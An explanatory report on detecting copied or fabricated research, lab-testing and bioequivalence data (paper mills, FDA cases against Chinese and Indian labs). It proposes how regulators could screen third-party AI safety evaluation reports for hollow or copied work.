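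This is less reassuring than it seems. About half the papers in the tests were suspect, and few of the others had Chinese first authors, so roughly nine in ten suspect papers must have had Chinese first authors. The papers the classifier missed were therefore about as likely to be Chinese as the ones it caught. To measure false positives, the researchers would need a large set of ordinary Chinese papers known to be genuine. A regulator would have the same problem if its reference set contained only long reports by well-funded AI evaluators.

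In a more encouraging test, the classifier flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. It had no information about these faulty materials. Some of the overlap may come from subject matter, since the classifier flags laboratory research more often than, for example, studies of end-of-life care. But the classifier and the earlier studies relied on different evidence, so their agreement on most of these papers makes a flag more credible.

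A flag shows only that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. BERT does not explain its scores, so nobody can check which features led to a flag. The researchers note that a flagged paper might not come from a paper mill. It could involve other misconduct, be flagged by mistake, or be original work that a mill later copied.

### What publishers do after a flag

Journals commonly follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association of editors and publishers, when they suspect copying or fabrication. Someone checks the concern, and the editor then asks the authors to explain it and provide the raw data, such as original images or files from laboratory instruments. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the editor may ask the authors' university to investigate. The journal can publish a warning in the meantime, and it retracts the paper if there is clear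 evidence that the findings are unreliable.

Raw data serve the same purpose as an AI evaluator's working papers. A paper mill can invent raw data too, but it has to make them agree with every figure it has published. *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025) recommends open data sharing as a frontline defence against fraud. If data were public from the start, investigators wouldn't have to rely on the person they suspected to provide them.

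Investigators can also check how often a paper is cited and read. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles, in which suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers. Rewording a paper would not hide that pattern.

Three journals already use the cancer classifier on new submissions. Editors make the final decisions, use several other tools and never reject a paper because of the classifier alone. They don't tell authors about a flag, so that mills can't learn which templates to change. As a result, honest authors can't correct a misunderstanding unless the journal takes the matter further.

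Human checks depend on the honesty of the people who make them. Richardson et al. describe networks of editors and authors who cooperate to publish papers that escape normal peer review. Five members of the gynaecological review mill had editorial roles. A publisher that sent every flag to the editor who had handled the paper could be asking someone involved in the misconduct to investigate it.

Publishers' responses vary widely. Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years, after buying the publisher Hindawi. MDPI acted more slowly on Oviedo-García's findings. In July 2025, 17 months after the company described its plans, Bishop checked 84 of the affected articles:

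- 46 showed no action;
- 13 had a notice that the journal was looking into them;
- 23 had a correction;
- 2 had lost the web page tab that displayed their reviews.

The usual correction was to delete the suspect review and remove the citations the reviewer had demanded. Deleting the review often changed the numbering of the remaining ones, which made it harder to match earlier criticism to the right review.

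Some publishers retract papers in batches under a single notice, in which they list several warning signs and state that one or more were present. Readers can't tell which signs the publisher found in a particular paper. Scancar and colleagues also point out that publishers have no uniform way of investigating, so the evidence behind Retraction Watch's paper-mill labels varies in strength. A classifier trained on papers with these labels may repeat the publishers' mistakes.

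Nobody appears to have published a count of authors whom journals wrongly accused after a text match, but innocent authors have certainly suffered for suspected misconduct by reviewers. MDPI requires at least two reviews per paper, so when it deleted a suspect review from a paper that had only two, it had to find a replacement. Some of the new reviewers wanted substantial changes to papers that the journal had accepted two or three years earlier. A few authors appear to have made the changes, and others did not.

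## Test laboratories caught by comparing data across submissions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has caught laboratories by comparing their measurements, which are much less likely than sentences to match by accident. A company that wants to sell a medical device often has to show that the device's materials won't harm patients. Many pay an outside laboratory for this testing and include its report in their FDA application. As with AI evaluations, the company that needs a good result chooses and pays the tester.

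Some of the tests use animals. To check for allergic reactions, for example, technicians expose guinea pigs to an extract of the device, examine their skin and weigh the animals before and after.

### The warning of 2024

The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (February 2024) warned device companies that a growing number of outside laboratories were supplying data they had fabricated or copied from other submissions. It told companies to check such data themselves, but acknowledged that a single company might struggle to recognise results copied from an unrelated application. The FDA can make that comparison because it receives applications from all the companies.

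Within weeks, inspectors visited two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou. Both received warning letters in September 2024.

Some of Mid-Link's data looked wrong even without a second report to compare it with. According to the FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), multiple animals in the same study had gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. Mid-Link's president and a study director agreed that this was impossible, and the director explained that when technicians couldn't get a stable reading, they added a number to the previous day's weight. Mid-Link did do some testing, since inspectors saw animals whose bandages and test material had fallen off.

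SDWH found duplicated data in its own reports of cell toxicity tests, which check whether a device's materials damage living cells. According to the FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), the laboratory retrained the people who edited reports, but not the study directors or quality staff who had signed them. By 13 March 2024 it had not amended the reports, and the FDA couldn't tell whether it had informed the clients.

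### All data rejected

In 2025, the FDA told Mid-Link that cell-toxicity studies from different dates had identical or nearly identical results, and that different groups of guinea pigs had identical sets of starting weights on different dates. In a study on pigs, the bleeding assessments and weight gains were implausible.

The FDA (2025) had asked Mid-Link to explain the anomalies, its failure to notice them, and the procedures that had allowed them, and to say whether other studies had the same problem and why anyone should trust the rest of its data. Mid-Link promised an investigation with outside experts but answered none of these questions. In February 2025 the FDA decided to reject all data from Mid-Link's studies until the laboratory resolved the matter.

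SDWH received the same penalty in May over guinea pig data that MedTech Dive reported as "highly improbable". The FDA stated in its bulletin *Notification of Data Integrity* that it had reached this finding through data analysis.

The FDA concluded that each laboratory had "copied the results of another study or created falsified or otherwise invalid data". It didn't have to decide which. Identical measurements can show that at least one set is false without revealing who invented it or how. The FDA also didn't have to prove that every other study was false, because it required the laboratory to show that its data were reliable.

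### The CCIC Huatongwei letter

By July 2026, the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. The FDA (2026) rejected all of the laboratory's data in a 51-page letter dated 12 June. The letter is unusually useful because it includes both the laboratory's explanations and the FDA's replies.

| What matched across studies | The laboratory's explanation | The FDA's reply |
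|---|---|---|
| Scores for tissue samples from rabbits | The pathologist had resigned, and the scoring standard was unclear | The study director had signed the records too, and an unclear standard doesn't explain identical scores |
| Guinea pigs' weights before and after the test, sometimes with the same animal number | Animals of similar size lived in similar conditions, perhaps with poor care | Animals vary even in identical conditions, and poor care would probably make them vary more |
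| Handwritten marks, signatures and dates in mouse studies | Staff photocopied blank forms that they had already signed and dated, to save time | The laboratory hadn't explained why the marks recording the observations were also identical |

The laboratory's first explanation was that different people might give different scores under an unclear standard, but this would make identical scores less likely. Its second was that it selected guinea pigs weighing between 300 and 330 grams. This explains why their starting weights were similar, but not why the same starting weight kept appearing with the same final weight.

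The laboratory also sent certificates about its animals and their housing. Three of these documents apparently came from SDWH, whose data the FDA was already rejecting.

Inspectors had found the source of some of the copying in January 2025. According to the FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), the records of nine guinea pig studies under four study directors contained the same six photocopied pages, including the results and the technicians' signatures. The laboratory also had report templates with the details to change marked in red type or brackets. The test results and overall conclusions were already filled in and not marked, so an employee who followed the template would have replaced the device's details and kept the finding that it was safe.

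Records from different studies can also contradict each other even when they contain no matching data. According to records at another laboratory, Jiangsu Kerbio, one employee shaved three rabbits for one study and weighed three for another at 17:19 on the same day. The FDA called this implausible in *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025), although each record would have looked normal by itself.

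### How many matching animals are too many?

Some matches will occur by chance in a large archive, as they do with prose. The FDA had received more than 100 guinea pig reports from CCIC Huatongwei. Suppose there are exactly 100, each with 30 animals. A balance that reads to 0.1 grams gives about 300 possible starting weights between 300 and 330 grams. If there are also 200 possible weight gains, and all 300 × 200 combinations are equally likely, any two animals have a 1 in 60,000 chance of sharing the same pair of weights.

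An investigator who compares one report with the other 99 makes 30 × 2,970 = 89,100 comparisons and should expect about 1.5 matches by chance. One or two matching animals would therefore not be suspicious. Ten or more would occur by chance in about 1 report in 270,000. If the animal numbers had to match too, the expected matches would fall to about 0.05.

These assumptions are too simple, because real weights cluster around an average, which makes matches more common. A regulator could estimate the true rate of matches from reports by laboratories it trusts. The calculation still shows why the FDA emphasised the number of matches in a report rather than the existence of any match.

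The lack of variation was suspicious too. Seven of the laboratory's studies involved 84 rabbits and 560 implantation sites, and staff had recorded no abnormal reaction at any site. If each site had an independent 1% chance of bleeding or inflammation, the probability of a clean record would be 0.99⁵⁶⁰, or about 0.4%. The laboratory replied that technicians recorded a symptom as normal if they judged the device hadn't caused it. That would explain the clean record without invented data, but it would also mean the record didn't reliably describe the animals' health.

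### Blood samples under new names

Drug regulators have found a similar problem in trials of generic medicines. The maker of a generic has to show that the product delivers about the same amount of drug into the blood as the original, at about the same speed. Healthy volunteers usually take both products on separate occasions. A contract laboratory measures the drug in their blood at set times to produce a concentration profile for each volunteer on each product.

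Several of the best-known cases involve Indian contract laboratories. In 2016 the FDA concluded that Semler had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. In 2021 it told drug companies to repeat studies by Panexcell and Synchron, and in 2024 studies by Synapse, because it could not rely on the data. In 2025 it did the same for possibly falsified laboratory-only studies by Raptim (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO*).

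*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes one way to rig a trial. The laboratory looks at the results partway through. If the generic is failing, the laboratory reanalyses blood from earlier volunteers under the names of new ones and swaps the labels of the generic and the original drug.

Suppose the generic produces peak concentrations 30% higher than the original, a ratio of 1.3. After the swap, the copied volunteers have a ratio of 1 / 1.3 = 0.77. Trials of this kind use the geometric mean, and √(1.3 × 0.77) is almost exactly 1, so the generic appears to match the original. Fuglsang warned that regulators' usual assessment methods would not detect this.

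The rigging leaves two patterns in the data. Supposedly different people have almost the same profile, and the volunteers split into one group with ratios above 1 and another with ratios below 1. FDA investigators found both in a case that the agency's training slides describe without naming the laboratory. Volunteers with overlapping profiles also appeared together on a notebook page in the freezer room. The FDA gave the inspection only its middle rating, which normally leaves corrections to the laboratory, but it recommended repeating all the laboratory's studies.

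### What the screening programs compare

Fuglsang wrote two sets of programs that regulators have used extensively. One, SaToWIB, compares pairs of concentration profiles to find ones that are unusually alike. The invented example below shows the principle, using each profile's average percentage difference from volunteer 3's as the score.

| Hours after the dose | Volunteer 3, generic | Volunteer 19, original | Volunteer 8, original |
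|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 42 | 25 |
| 2 | 88 | 86 | 61 |
| 4 | 63 | 65 | 80 |
| 8 | 30 | 29 | 44 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| Average difference from volunteer 3 | | 2% | 42% |

Volunteers 3 and 19 could be the same person even though their numbers differ slightly, because a laboratory that measures the same blood twice rarely gets exactly the same reading. A search for identical numbers would miss this pair, so the program needs a similarity score and a threshold, as near-duplicate detection does.

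The other set, called Buster, checks for a change in the results partway through a trial. One possible check counts runs, which are unbroken sequences of volunteers on the same side of the average. If 12 of 24 volunteers are above the average and 12 are below, a random order would produce about 13 runs on average. A laboratory that swapped the labels after the twelfth volunteer could produce just two runs, which would happen by chance in about one in 1.35 million such trials.

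The FDA has its own program, DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny). BEBAC (2024), a consultancy that specialises in bioequivalence trials, lists it among regulators' tools for detecting fraud, along with simple charts of the ratio between the two products in each batch of samples.

The main weakness of this method is the difficulty of setting how similar two profiles must be to count as duplicates. Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis*, note that duplicated profiles have led to hundreds of withdrawn marketing authorisations, yet no formal test for duplication exists. Some people absorb and clear a drug in much the same way, and a trial with 24 volunteers and two products has 48 profiles, or 1,128 pairs, so the closest pair may look suspicious even in a trial with genuine data.

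Their solution is to create duplicates on purpose by having the laboratory measure some volunteers' complete sets of samples a second time. An investigator can then see how similar two profiles from the same blood are. With a suitable scoring method, these known duplicates were more alike than profiles from different blood. For example, if repeats of the same blood usually differed by 2% to 5%, and the closest profiles from different people differed by 12%, a threshold between 5% and 12% would separate them. Fuglsang and colleagues present this as a first step towards a formal test.

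Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for DABERS or SaToWIB. It would probably vary from drug to drug, because people vary much more in their responses to some drugs than to others. The base rate of copied data is just as uncertain. *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia* covers 590 trials, of which the Saudi regulator rejected 21, or 3.6%, over concerns about the study centre. Those concerns need not have involved copied data, so 3.6% is only a rough indication of how often a regulator distrusts a laboratory.

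The programs can also miss serious fraud. BEBAC's list of known tricks includes giving volunteers only the original product and labelling half the samples as the generic. Every profile would then be real and different, although nobody had taken the generic. An AI evaluator could do the equivalent by testing last year's model and reporting the results under the new model's name. In *Questions about data manipulation*, a forum discussion among specialists, one contributor says that a laboratory may have manipulated other studies even if one shows no warning signs.

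### Why copied results count for more

Two laboratories may describe a method in the same words and both have carried it out, but results should differ from one test to the next. If two reports share 30 pairs of guinea pig weights, the weights in at least one of them are almost certainly false.

The results are the evidence that testing took place, so if an evaluator copied them, the report no longer has that evidence. The evaluator may have run the test and pasted in the wrong table, but then the published conclusion isn't based on that test.

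Identical results can still be innocent, most often because few results were possible. In the guinea pig test, technicians score skin reactions on a short scale, and a safe device should produce a zero for nearly every animal, so two genuine reports on safe devices could have identical columns of zeros. The animals' weights are more useful to an investigator because they can take hundreds of values and have little to do with whether the device is safe. Someone inventing a report may also be less careful with numbers that don't affect the conclusion.

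Rounding can also make different results look the same. Success rates of 71.6% and 72.4% both become 72% in a summary. An investigator should compare the most precise figures available before counting a match.

Studies may also share a control group, the untreated cells or animals used for comparison. SDWH tested samples from several studies together on one 96-well plate. If those studies had used the same untreated cells, their reports could legitimately have contained identical control values. But shared controls have to come from the same experiment, so they can't explain Mid-Link's matching results from different dates. In AI evaluation, two reports may compare new models with the same older model or the same group of human experts, and the figures for that older model or group should match.

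### Two models and 300 questions

Suppose an evaluator gives two unrelated models a 20-question test of dangerous biological knowledge, and both get 14 right. If each model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, they will get the same total about 14% of the time, so a matching total is not a good reason to suspect a hollow evaluation.

Now suppose the test has 300 questions and the investigator has both models' results on each one. Both got questions 1 to 6 right, question 7 wrong, and so on, matching on all 300. Two capable models will often agree because they find the same questions easy. But even if they agree on 85% of questions on average, and the agreements are otherwise independent, the chance that they agree on all 300 is 0.85³⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10²¹.

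The result depends heavily on how often the two models are expected to agree. If the test is so easy that they agree on 99% of questions, they will match on all 300 about 5% of the time. Two versions of one model may also agree much more often than unrelated models do. The investigator should therefore estimate this rate from similar pairs of models that different evaluators have tested separately.

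Small changes wouldn't hide the copying. If someone copied the outcomes and altered ten of them, the two sets would still agree on 290 questions. The expected number is 255, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 6, so 290 is more than five standard deviations too high. An author could avoid this by inventing a new set of outcomes, but would then have to make the easy and hard questions look realistic.

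The explanation may be innocent. The developer may have released one model under two names, its servers may have sent the evaluator's questions to the older model by mistake, or the evaluator may have loaded the wrong results file. The developer's query log and the dates on the evaluator's files should show which of these happened. If the two models are different, the second report contains no valid test of the second model, whether the cause was fraud or a mistake.

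Few evaluation reports include outcomes for each question, but evaluators could supply them confidentially without revealing the questions. A list of 300 ones and zeros is enough for this comparison and contains no information about how to make a pathogen.

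## How a regulator could screen AI evaluation reports

The FDA could match guinea pig weights across studies because every device company sends it an application. To compare AI evaluations in the same way, a regulator would need an archive of reports and the power to ask for the records behind a suspicious one. No regulator appears to have announced such a programme, but several governments have started to collect some of the documents it would need.

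### Who holds the reports

The European Commission's AI Office has the role most similar to the FDA's. It enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of the most advanced models. Most of these developers have signed the EU's code of practice, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers send the office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. They may redact only what national security law requires. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. These samples would be especially useful for screening, because an author who had done no testing would have to invent or copy them, and the office could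 search for the same samples in other reports.

Developers must also include any available reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The office may therefore receive a developer's summary of an evaluation and never see the evaluator's own report.

Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, request access to a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can fine developers for incomplete or misleading answers, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient. The Commission prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". All these powers apply to developers, so the office would probably have to get an evaluator's working papers through the developer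 or rely on the evaluator's cooperation.

American states receive less information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted original for five years.

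The act doesn't require an outside evaluation or expressly give the state a right to see an evaluator's report. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for full reports without a new law. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that unknowingly repeated the findings of a hollow evaluation might escape a penalty, because the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

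California's SB 53 has similar rules. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it requires large developers to disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

Two more Californian laws, both from September 2026, concern the evaluators. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the first, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting any audit the law covers. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The auditor gives its signed report to the company it audited. The summary mentions no copy for the state, so the registry alone would not create an archive of reports.

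A screening programme would benefit from two rules in a 2025 draft of AB 1405. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, auditors would have had to keep documents supporting their results for at least ten years. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described exceptions that would have let auditors disclose confidential information to government regulators and to organisations that review the quality of auditors' work. The summary of the final law mentions neither rule.

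The other law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organisations will report to the state every year, but developers don't have to hire one, which the software industry group BSA welcomed. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first American state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to the news service MLex (2026).

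Congress has passed no comparable law. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have required third-party audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers Trahan's revised version and two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check records directly.

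A body outside government could also hold the archive. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could compare an evaluator's reports across several developers, which no single developer can do.

### How accountants look for copied audits

The AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 security reports, already has a procedure for finding copied ones. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. In May 2026, the AICPA told these reviewers how to respond if a firm's SOC 2 reports might be generic. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 audits as a risk factor.

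The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the procedure. Reviewers first ask which software platforms the firm uses, whether its timetables are realistic and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers suggest a higher risk, they select several audits, often about five, led by different partners. They compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, focusing on the parts that require judgement about each client. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or testing procedures are warning signs.

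An audit breaches professional standards if the firm failed to design its work around the client's own risks. Reviewers class such an audit as "nonconforming", and they don't have to prove that a test never happened. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review completed audits.

An AI regulator could do the same by requiring evaluators to give reasons specific to each model. A copied explanation would be direct evidence that the evaluator had broken this rule, and the regulator could require one specific to the model without having to show that tests were missing. A common source is only weak evidence of missing tests, but that would matter only if the regulator also wanted to call the evaluation hollow.

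The small sample also keeps false alarms down, because five reports form only ten pairs. Sampling five works well if a firm copies nearly every audit, but if it copies only one in ten, a random five has about an 8% chance of including at least two copies. Matching sample sizes are also weaker evidence of copying in AI, where evaluators often use the same published tests.

### A screening procedure

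An AI regulator could combine the accountants' approach with the methods from other fields.

1. **Collect the full reports.** The regulator obtains each third-party evaluation without redactions, together with its appendices and the outcome for each test question. It asks which templates and language models the evaluator used, and it keeps old versions when new ones replace them.
2. **Remove required text.** A program deletes legal notices, standard definitions and wording that a reporting standard prescribes. The regulator publishes a list of what it removes, so honest evaluators know that they needn't reword those passages.
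3. **Score the sections that require judgement.** The program compares matching sections, such as the reasons for the conclusion. It ranks pairs by the same evaluator separately from pairs by different evaluators.
4. **Check errors and results.** A second search looks for shared mistakes, leftover model names, impossible percentages and repeated results. It covers every report, including those with low similarity scores.
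5. **Have a specialist read the flagged pairs.** The specialist judges how much the two models differ and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a shared protocol or a second draft of the same report.
6. **Request working papers.** The first request covers only the tests in question. The regulator separately asks the developer when the evaluator used the model and how many queries it sent.
7. **Hear the evaluator.** The evaluator sees the matching passages and can explain them, supply further records or correct the report.
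8. **Rerun a sample of the tests.** If doubts remain, an independent team repeats some of the tests on the same version of the model.

The specialist will clear many reports after reading them. Under the EU code, for example, developers update the Model Reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, so two successive versions should match closely. Each update must include a change log, which the specialist could use to check whether the sections that should have changed did.

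The procedure can also end without a finding of fraud. The FDA rejected laboratories' data without deciding whether staff had copied or invented them. An AI regulator could likewise decide that a report doesn't support its conclusion and leave the question of intent to a separate investigation.

### How many flags would be right?

Imagine an archive of 400 reports, of which 20 are hollow. If the program catches 80% of the hollow reports and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it produces:

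- 20 × 0.80 = 16 correct flags;
- 380 × 0.05 = 19 false flags.

Precision is 16/35, or about 46%. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 4 false flags and raise precision to about 81%.

These rates apply to whole reports, but the program compares pairs. The archive contains 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs. If the program wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces about 80 false matches. If the errors are independent, each sound report would then have a 1 − 0.999³⁹⁹ = 33% chance of at least one false match.

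| Error rate for each pair | False pairs in the archive | Sound reports wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 125 of 380 (33%) | 11% |
| 0.013% | 10 | 19 of 380 (5%) | 46% |
| 0.0025% | 2 | 4 of 380 (1%) | 81% |

The regulator can avoid much of this problem by comparing fewer pairs. For example, it could compare only reports on similar tests, or start with a report it already knows to be hollow.

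Precision also depends on the base rate. With the same 80% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, precision would be about 14% if only 4 of the 400 reports were hollow, and 80% if 80 of them were.

Even a precision of 46% could save a great deal of work. Suppose the specialist reads all 35 flagged reports and clears 15 of the 19 sound ones and 1 of the 16 hollow ones. The regulator then requests working papers for the remaining 19 reports, of which 15 are hollow. In a random sample of 19 reports, it would expect only one to be hollow. If it takes one day to read each flagged report and five days to examine each set of working papers, the work would take 130 days, compared with 2,000 days to examine the papers for the whole archive.

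The assumed 80% is the weakest part of this calculation. An evaluator who invents a fresh report each time leaves nothing to match, so the regulator should also examine the working papers for some randomly chosen reports. These random checks would catch some of the hollow reports the program missed, and over several years they would give a rough estimate of the base rate.

### Too few reports to set a threshold

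An archive of 400 frontier AI evaluations is still hypothetical. Staufer and colleagues scored only 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, and some of those came from developers. A regulator starting now might have a reference set of 30 sound reports. Even if none of them exceeded its threshold, the false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. The regulator would need about 300 sound reports with no false flags to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

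Separate thresholds for each evaluator and each type of test would leave even fewer reports in each group.

The share of hollow reports that the program catches is even harder to measure, because no public collection of known hollow AI evaluations exists. The regulator could hire writers to produce some, but a small trial would leave a wide margin of error. If the program caught 16 of 20 fakes, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Real offenders might also copy more carefully than the hired writers.

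The regulator would do better to rank pairs of reports by score than to set a pass mark. If a specialist can read 20 pairs a year, the regulator can select the 20 highest-scoring pairs, plus any pair with shared errors or repeated results. A score would then only determine the order of reading, and nobody could cite it as a measured probability of misconduct. Reports that pass a random check of their working papers can join the reference set, which would gradually give the regulator the data it lacks.

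### Logs, repeat tests and embedded assessors

Text screening is an easy way to decide which reports to examine, but a regulator should use better evidence when it has access to it. The easiest direct check is to compare the report with the developer's record of the evaluator's queries. If a report describes 3,000 test runs but the developer's servers received 50 queries, the evaluator needs to explain the discrepancy, even if no other report contains similar wording.

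The EU *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* complicates this check because it bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. The rule makes sense, because a developer could otherwise study the questions and prepare its next model for them. It would probably still let the developer record when the evaluator sent queries and how many. The evaluator could keep the transcripts, and the regulator could compare their dates and number with the developer's record.

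A query count can expose thin testing. Under the code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations, so a regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation if the record showed that all the queries were sent in one afternoon. A high count can't establish that the tests were good, since an evaluator could send thousands of pointless questions.

Repeating a test provides stronger evidence but costs more. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how outsiders can repeat tests to confirm a developer's results. Assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. They need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Some methods may also be too sensitive to share.

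The Frontier Model Forum also points out that models don't always give the same answer twice, so a repeat test must allow for chance. Suppose a model gets the same outcome on 95% of questions when retested, while two unrelated models agree on 85%. The regulator obtains the evaluator's original outcomes, then has an independent team rerun 100 randomly chosen questions. If the evaluator tested this model, about 95 outcomes should match, with a standard deviation of about 2, compared with only about 85 if it copied the outcomes from an unrelated model. Comparing total scores could miss the copying, because the two models might have the same total.

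The regulator should obtain the original outcomes before it announces which questions it will rerun. It would also need developers to keep each tested version available for a year or two, because a rerun on an updated model could give different results even if the first evaluator did everything properly.

Newer arrangements put evaluators inside the developer's offices or systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential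 information and ask for a delay.

Embedded assessors make a completely invented evaluation much less likely, because their work leaves traces in the developer's systems and the developer's staff see the assessors regularly. If their agreed scope allowed it, the assessors could also check whether another evaluator's tests took place.

Embedding assessors at a developer does less to prevent other kinds of hollow evaluation. An assessor with excellent access can still run too few tests or decide on a conclusion in advance, and someone who works beside a developer's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Embedded assessors also work at only a few of the largest developers, so a regulator would still need another way to check evaluations elsewhere.

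METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a program that ignored who wrote each report might rank METR's reports on the two companies among the most suspicious in the archive.

### Redacted and reworded reports

Redaction can make sound reports look like copies. Suppose two reports have 1,000 distinct shingles each and share 300, all boilerplate. Their Jaccard similarity is 300 / 1,700 = 0.18. If each developer redacts 500 shingles of findings that the reports don't share, the similarity rises to 300 / 700 = 0.43. A regulator should therefore compare complete reports, or at least mark every redaction and exclude any section that has lost most of its text.

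Some findings, such as those from biological weapons evaluations, are too dangerous to collect in one archive, which spies and criminals might target. Evaluators could keep those sections and run the regulator's program themselves, sending back only hashes of the shingles. Matching hashes would reveal shared wording without exposing most of the text, although an attacker could still guess common phrases, hash them and look for matches. A dishonest evaluator could also run the program on an altered report, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the evaluator and check the hashes against the original.

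A more basic weakness of comparing reports is that a dishonest evaluator who knows about the comparison can have a language model reword each copy in minutes.

The regulator can make copying harder to hide by rewording if it compares the facts in reports as well as the sentences. A reworded report may still give the same reasons in the same order, repeat an impossible sample size or contain the same outcomes for 300 questions. To hide all of this, an evaluator would need to invent new results that fitted the developer's query record, which would take much of the effort that copying was meant to save.

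Text screening will probably work best on reports written before evaluators expected it and could adapt their wording, so a regulator should collect existing reports as soon as it can. It should expect wording to become less informative in later reports, and spend more of its budget for those on random checks of logs and results.

### Fairness to evaluators

A mistaken accusation could ruin an evaluator. Developers might stop hiring it or cut off its access to new models, and readers would doubt its earlier findings. A rumour could start this harm before the regulator reaches a decision, so the regulator should keep flags confidential until it has heard from the evaluator.

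Brundage and colleagues want audits to give AI companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them improperly influence the conclusions. An evaluator under suspicion should have at least the same protection. The regulator would need to give the evaluator the matching passages, explain how it found them and allow enough time for a reply. Those details would show a dishonest evaluator what to disguise next time, which is why some journals keep their flags secret. Secrecy is harder for a regulator to justify, because its decision could end an organisation's work.

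Someone other than the first reader should make the decision. The AICPA does something similar by having a subject expert check whether a peer reviewer reached the right conclusion about an audit. AI evaluation is a small field, so the first reader may well know the evaluators or compete with them for contracts. Removing the evaluators' names before the first reading would help, though a specialist might still recognise their work.

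A small evaluator may reuse a template because it can't afford an editor, and a request for every log and draft might stop its other work for weeks. The regulator could start by requesting the records of one or two tests and pay for any rerun itself.

Some evaluators may not have query logs. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes, and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of it running a model. If a regulator asked such an evaluator for query logs, it might have none because its partners ran the models. The regulator should ask who ran each test before it treats missing logs as a warning sign.

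Developers could also misuse the system. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could search the evaluator's reports for standard phrases and complain that the evaluator used a template. California's registry will accept misconduct reports from any individual, so the state may receive complaints of this kind. A regulator can limit the damage by screening every report the same way, whether or not its findings are favourable, and by asking complainants for evidence about the tests as well as the wording.
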